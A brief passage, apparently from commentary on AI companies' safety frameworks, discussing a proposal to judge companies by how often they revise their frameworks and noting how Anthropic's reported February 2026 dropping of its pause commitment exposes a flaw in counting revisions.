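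He therefore suggested judging companies less on rigor than on how often they revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the open questions they had listed. The weakness of counting revisions became clear in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, a change that would count as progress.
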